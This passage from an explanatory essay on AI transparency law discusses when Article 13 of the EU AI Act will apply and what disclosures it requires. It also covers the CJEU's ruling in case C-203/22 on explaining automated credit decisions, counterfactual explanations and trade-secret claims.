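Nobody can yet measure whether the disclosures required by Article 13 of the EU AI Act will build users' understanding and trust, because the article does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it starts on 2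 August 2028.

The requirement to state what could change the system's accuracy is promising because it gives users more than an overall figure. Under this requirement, the information sheet for Epic's first sepsis model would have had to include foreseeable reasons a hospital might get a worse result, such as a different definition of sepsis.

The wording still lets providers choose the metrics and report results for particular groups only "when appropriate". The requirements to be "concise" and "complete" also conflict. A provider worried about fines will probably favour completeness, which could produce a long document that protects the provider but that few people finish.

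The Act gives deployers a reason to read the instructions, because they must use a high-risk system according to them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. HTI-1 put duties on developers but none on hospitals. A European hospital that ignores its supplier's warnings may be breaking the law, although its doctors may know the instructions only through whatever training it gives them.

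Article 13 would probably not help the lawyer even if she worked in Paris. The Act classes AI as high-risk when courts use it to research or interpret facts and law, but it does not list ordinary document review by a private law firm.

### Why handing over a formula does not explain a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a separate right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. This right is meant to let people understand the decision well enough to challenge it.

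The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means in case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK some information about the assessment, but that information suggested that CK's credit was good.

The Court held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might write, "We would have approved the contract if you had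 lived at your address for three years instead of one."

This is an output explanation, since it concerns one person's result. But the Court's reasoning also applies to general disclosures, because readers can fail to understand even an accurate and complete text.

The experiments partly support the Court. In the admissions study by Cheng and colleagues, people learned more about the algorithm when they could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. But in the apartment experiments, a short formula helped people predict the model's output. The Court objected to complex formulas, so a simple one might meet its standard.

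Nobody seems to have tested whether people who receive the kind of explanation the Court suggested better understand the decisions made about them or challenge them more successfully. One weakness of these explanations is that they can leave out factors that mattered, because several different changes could usually have reversed the same decision. CK might have got the contract with a higher income, a different address or a different age. A company can mention only the change that sounds most reasonable, and the customer would never learn that age had counted too.

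Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company can't refuse for that reason alone. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where the method behind his COMPAS scores stayed secret.
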